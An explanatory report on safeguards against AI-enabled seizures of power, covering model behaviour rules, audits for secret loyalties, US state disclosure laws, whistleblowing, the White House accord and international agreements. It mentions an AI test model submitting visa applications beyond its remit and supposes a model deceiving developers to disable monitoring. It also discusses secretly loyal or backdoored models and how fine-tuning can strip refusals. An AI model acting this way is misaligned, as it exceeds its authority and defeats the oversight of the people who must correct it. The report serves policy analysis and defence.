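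## What would getting through the transition safely require?

A rule about who may use an AI system works only if somebody can check that the developer follows it. A company could promise to sell its best model but keep a better one secret, or sell a model that secretly serves its chief executive. Besides good decisions about access, a safe transition therefore requires that nobody can direct the strongest systems in secret, that outsiders know which systems exist, that several independent parties have the power to say no, and that everyone has time to adapt. By December 2026, companies and governments had started on all of this, mostly through voluntary promises.

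### Rules against helping with a power grab

Developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and train the models to follow them. Some of these documents include an instruction to refuse to help with a coup.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude asks the model to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that seizing power has historically required. It tells Claude to refuse to help with an illegitimate seizure, even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether the people involved are still accountable to courts or elections, and whether they are acting openly. OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits using the company's models for mass surveillance or to erode civic participation, and requires the models to comply with the law.

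Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September. According to THE Journal, the code ranks human control above capability and autonomy, so a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and wants a revised version to guide development from 2027. Putting human control first protects well against misaligned AI but less well against a coup, because the human in control may be planning it.

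Anthropic's approach has the opposite problem, because a model that judges legitimacy could wrongly refuse to help a lawful government. Law-following AI is a compromise. In 2025 the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI agents refuse to break certain important laws, such as constitutional and criminal law, whoever gives the order. They call an agent that would break such laws for its master an "AI henchman". Legislatures and courts would decide what the AI must refuse, which is easier to defend than letting a company decide.

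Davidson and colleagues point out that some steps towards a coup may be legal, including building a secret loyalty into a model, so developers would have to forbid them separately. They also suggest, more tentatively, that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. Putting down a citizens' uprising would then require human soldiers, who could refuse.

A developer can rewrite its own rules or train a model without them. Anthropic said in January that its constitution covered its general-access models and that some specialised models did not fully fit it. Davidson and colleagues want companies to keep logs and review them for patterns, because a model may not recognise its part in a coup. The reviews would compare what people ask for with what their jobs require.

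### Audits and security that bind executives too

Lamerton and Roger found that an auditor who can only talk to a model will probably miss a secret loyalty. Davidson and colleagues want auditors to have access to the model's internals, its training data, the code that produced both, and the history of changes to that code.

Security should make it harder to insert a secret loyalty into a model. Companies mostly design their security against outsiders and junior staff, but senior executives are best placed to insert a loyalty because they can demand access that nobody else has. Davidson and colleagues recommend that one team write the rules of behaviour, another turn them into training data, and a third train the model. Several people would review all the code. Anyone who wanted to use a version that doesn't refuse requests would need approval from several others, or the company could avoid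 making such a version.

Different groups of people would have to stay in charge of different stages of the work, even after AI could do all of it. Suppose a conspirator needs help from four teams, and each has an independent 10% chance of containing someone willing to give it. The chance of finding help in all four is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. But dividing the work among teams would give no protection if AI systems loyal to one executive did the work of all four.

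A company can also take a digital fingerprint of a model's weights just after training and store copies of it in several safe places. If somebody later alters the weights, the fingerprint will no longer match. A match shows only that nobody has changed the weights since training, and the model may already have had the loyalty by then.

The main unsolved problem is fine-tuning, the further training that staff routinely give models for their research. Any fine-tuning run could remove a model's refusals or add a secret loyalty, but requiring several approvals for each run would slow the company's work considerably. As a final check, Davidson and colleagues want a team of testers to try, under realistic conditions, to get hold of an unrestricted model and to insert a secret loyalty, because if the testers can do it, an executive could too.

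Very few of these measures are compulsory. No US state requires an audit for secret loyalties, and a chief executive could end most of the measures unless a regulator, a customer or the board insisted on them.

### What developers must tell the authorities

Outsiders cannot object to a system they have never heard of. Three American states have passed laws that require developers to disclose more, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes how closely the laws follow the same template. The first was the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). New York's RAISE Act took its final form in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The strictest duties in all three laws apply to developers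 that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* explains that the European Union's code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that refuses to sign the code, as Meta did, still has to meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

| Rules | What they require on internal use | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum penalty |
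|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Confidential summaries of risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same, but the state must agree to a different schedule | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
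| Illinois's SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU code of practice | Security for unreleased models, but a full report only before a model goes on the market | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

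The American penalties are tiny for companies of this size. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about ten minutes. The European maximum for the same company would be $1.5 billion, or 11 days of revenue.

Earlier versions of both states' laws were stricter. California lawmakers cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million, removed contractors from its whistleblower protections, and made assessments of internal use confidential instead of public, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York cut the RAISE Act's penalties from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the state also dropped independent audits and whistleblower protections.

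The state laws still cover internal use, which matters most for a secret project. A developer's published safety framework must describe how it reviews risks before using a model extensively in-house and how it handles models that get around oversight. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined. The European code is weaker on internal use. According to ALLAI (2025), a developer must send its model report to the EU's AI Office before placing the model on the market, so a model used only by its developer may never need one. Like the state laws, the code covers protecting unreleased models against both insiders and outsiders. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also sets short deadlines for reporting the worst incidents, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for the theft of a model's weights.

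A larger gap is that the state laws hardly cover power grabs by humans. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The AI must also help with a weapon of mass destruction, evade control, or commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A chief executive who personally directed an AI to hack a government would be overseeing it, so the attack might not count. The laws also exclude lawful activity by the federal government. A model that deceives its developer can count as an incident, but it is doubtful whether a secretly loyal model would count as deceiving its developer if the developer's chief executive ordered the loyalty.

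Illinois's audit is the most promising of these measures. The auditor can see unredacted documents, must have no financial interest in the developer, and cannot receive a fee that depends on the result. These rules partly answer Karpf's objection that embedded evaluators would go easy on a future employer, although the company still chooses and pays the auditor. The audit mainly checks whether a developer has obeyed the law and followed its own framework. If the framework doesn't cover secret loyalties, the auditor has no particular reason to look for them.

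Congress could remove all of these state duties. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the duties conflict with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal law. One national standard would be simpler for developers and could be safer if it were at least as strict.

### Who can blow the whistle?

Employees may be the first to notice that something is wrong. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger. If a dismissed employee shows that reporting contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, and must keep each report from any executive accused in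 it.

But the law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who found strange examples in the training data would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects people who report illegal activity, and building a secret loyalty may not be illegal.

Whistleblowers will also become rarer if AI replaces staff. Davidson and colleagues suggest that AI systems could partly fill this role by alerting independent people when somebody asks for help with a coup. This could catch a careless official, but an executive who controls the model could switch off the alerts. Keeping people in important jobs, even when AI could do them more cheaply, seems more reliable.

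### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary agreements. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The voluntary reviews under the executive order of 2 June gave agencies no authority to approve or block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains. The framework for these reviews was secret, and in September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to President Trump asking him to publish it.

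On 29 September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). They promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls the accord voluntary. Trump has called it "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court.

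The accord at first had no deadlines, but the companies accepted some in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

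These are useful steps, especially for companies that had no outside auditor. But a company could wait until 31 December to hire an auditor and then give it nothing important to read, and the accord sets no date by which the auditor must finish. The companies could also withdraw, or the administration could lose interest. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. That would help most if Congress did it through legislation, because a president can easily reverse an executive order.

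### Several parties that can say no

Information about a dangerous project is of little use to people who cannot stop it. The president can currently restrict a model within hours, as the June export controls showed, and a company can refuse a contract. But neither power is a reliable check on a plan that the president and the company both support.

Government purchasing could help without a new regulator. Davidson and colleagues recommend that armies buy autonomous systems from several providers, and that those providers use AI from different developers. Otherwise, a secret loyalty in one developer's AI could end up in every provider's products.

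Suppose each developer has an independent 5% chance of having secretly compromised its systems. An army with one supplier then has a 5% chance that all of its systems are compromised. With three suppliers of equal size, there is a 14% chance that at least one is compromised, but only a 0.7% chance that two or more are. Three suppliers are safer than one if the loyal two thirds of the army can stop the compromised third. Past coups have needed only a few battalions, so the loyal forces would have to act quickly.

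No one person should command too many of these weapons either. Davidson and colleagues suggest that human officers could each control a small group, so that a general would need many officers to agree before using them all. Alternatively, large operations could require several people's approval, and a court could veto unlawful orders. Each weapon should also have a remote off switch that works without the AI's cooperation. Whoever holds the switches would have considerable power, so several institutions should probably share control of them.

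Contracts between governments and developers could give both sides a veto over especially dangerous uses. Davidson and colleagues consider this one of the more practical options. The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War suggests that this would work only if every leading developer insisted on a veto.

The American government can choose among several suppliers in December 2026 only because the market happens to offer them. A law requiring several suppliers would at least make the government explain why it wanted to depend on one.

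### International agreements that could buy time

None of the rules described so far limits how fast a developer may improve its AI, and a long slowdown would need China's agreement as well as America's.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from 9 November, is the most recent attempt at an agreement between countries and companies. According to The Next Web, six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The alerts could help a hospital in one country prepare for an attack that had already hit another country. But the signatories set no deadlines or common limit on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

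A stricter agreement would need limits that rivals can verify. Training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, and the data centres that hold them use enough power to be hard to hide. Inspectors could count the chips and check records of how they were used. Such limits would slow the race and could reduce the risk that developers lose control of their models. They would work less well against advances in software, which a company could make on chips that inspectors had already approved.

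MIRI's researchers published a draft treaty for their proposed halt in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and move all but small groups of chips into monitored sites. That limit is a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, then in just over four years developers could achieve with 10²⁴ operations what now takes 10²⁶. The draft treaty therefore also restricts some research. Those restrictions would be much harder to verify, because a few people can come up with better methods without a data centre.

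A halt would prevent a small group from having exclusive access to superintelligence, because nobody would have it. It would also delay the benefits and give the inspectors a great deal of power. The largest difficulty is that the United States and China would both have to join, and either could later leave. If MIRI is right about the chance of extinction, a halt is clearly worth these drawbacks. Someone who thinks the chance is a few per cent might still want the monitoring, so that a halt would be possible if new evidence pointed to a higher risk.

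Several countries could also build the most advanced AI together. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar have suggested modelling such a project on Intelsat, an organisation that countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States held a majority of the votes at first, but major decisions also needed support from other members. A similar arrangement could attract a leading country because that country would keep most of its influence.

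Davidson and colleagues give a less encouraging example, the wartime Quebec Agreement, which set up a joint committee of the United States, Britain and Canada to manage the development of nuclear weapons. In 1946, Congress passed a law that cut the partners off from American nuclear secrets. A partner's veto lasts only while the leading country needs its help. Members of an AI project would be safer if some of the chips were on their own territory and nobody could run the finished model without several members' keys.

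Any central project, national or international, would also need safeguards against its own leaders. Davidson and colleagues want legislators, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee it, and suggest that a legislature could approve its top appointments. Several companies could sell access to the models it trained, so that the project's leaders would not be the only ones deciding who could use them.

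Promises to share the benefits could make all of these agreements easier to reach, if somebody could make the winner keep those promises. Under one proposal, the windfall clause, companies would commit to giving away part of any profits above an extremely high threshold. Making this commitment costs them almost nothing today. Handing over some assets early, such as shares or computing power, would be more convincing than promising money later.

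### Could a leader simply remove the safeguards?

Somebody powerful enough to take over a country may also be able to dismiss the auditors, rewrite the model's rules and stop the reports. Davidson and colleagues accept that this is a real risk, but still think the safeguards could substantially reduce the danger of a coup.

One argument for safeguards is that no leader controls all of them. A chief executive cannot abolish government oversight, and a minister cannot remove limits that a supplier has built into its systems. Safeguards with a clear purpose and few drawbacks are also harder to remove, because a leader has to give a reason for removing them. The people most likely to plot a coup begin with modest aims, so many would never consider one unless they saw an easy opportunity. Leaders who don't yet know who will have the strongest AI also have a reason to support limits on everyone.

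The reply is persuasive if different people control the safeguards. Suppose a leader has to remove five safeguards, and each removal has an independent 30% chance of provoking enough resistance to stop the plan. The chance that at least one removal stops the plan is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If the leader can suspend all five with a single emergency order, the chance may be only about 30%. A few safeguards under separate control could therefore be more protective than many that one person can cancel.

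Davidson and colleagues want the safeguards in place before AI can meaningfully help with a coup, because after that the people with the most to lose from the safeguards may have the best AI advice on how to avoid them.

### A sudden advance under the present rules

Suppose that on Monday 4 January 2027, a large Californian developer discovers that its newest model makes AI research ten times as fast. The company signed the White House accord and does business in New York and Illinois. It plans to use the model only internally.

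On the first day, the researchers and executives know about the model. The company's framework should lead it to assess the risks before using the model widely, but the company does not need anyone's permission to use it. The new safety team and the external auditor may find out that week if the company tells them.

The deadlines for reporting incidents (24 hours, 72 hours and, in California, 15 days) then pass without a report, because they apply only when something has gone wrong, and a sudden advance is not an incident. The federal government's requests have much the same limit. In October, after an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, the government's AI task force told companies to report and fix rogue behaviour at once (Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force is also building a system to warn the government early of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks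 and other problems, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. It has 120 days, until about 12 February, to settle how the government should handle AI. The model in this example has not misbehaved, so the company could reasonably think it had nothing to report.

By 31 January, a committee of the board may have met and heard about the model.

State officials would probably learn of it in spring. If the company sent its last summaries of internal risks on 31 December, the next would be due around 31 March, 86 days after the discovery. At ten times the normal speed, the company would have made more than two years of ordinary progress by then. The summary might be vague, and only officials with a specific need could read it. New York's law lets these officials pass it to other parts of government. California's law provides for forwarding incident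 reports and employees' reports, but does not mention these summaries.

The public and the EU's AI Office might never find out, because a company doesn't have to report to them until it releases a model. The states' yearly public reports will cover incidents, but with the companies' names removed.

A report from the company or a warning from an employee could speed this up. If the model deceived its developers on 20 January to disable their monitoring, New York and Illinois should hear within 72 hours of the company finding out, and California within 15 days, provided that the company judged the deception serious enough to require a report. A safety employee could also warn the attorney general on the first day, but would need reasonable cause to believe there was a specific danger of catastrophe. A fear that the chief executive had too much power might not qualify.

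A company can choose to do better. If the developer were Anthropic, government testers might hear within weeks, because after the June export controls it promised them early access. But a developer with something to hide would not make such a promise, or would break it.

The simplest improvement would be a duty to report large gains in ability, whether or not any harm has occurred. Davidson and colleagues want outside evaluators to see a powerful model before its developer starts using it internally. They also want the information to reach many employees, the executive branch and legislators from every major party, so that no single official could suppress it. If AI were progressing at ten times the normal speed, a report 72 hours after the discovery would leave outsiders only about a month of ordinary progress behind when they first heard of the model, instead of more than two years.
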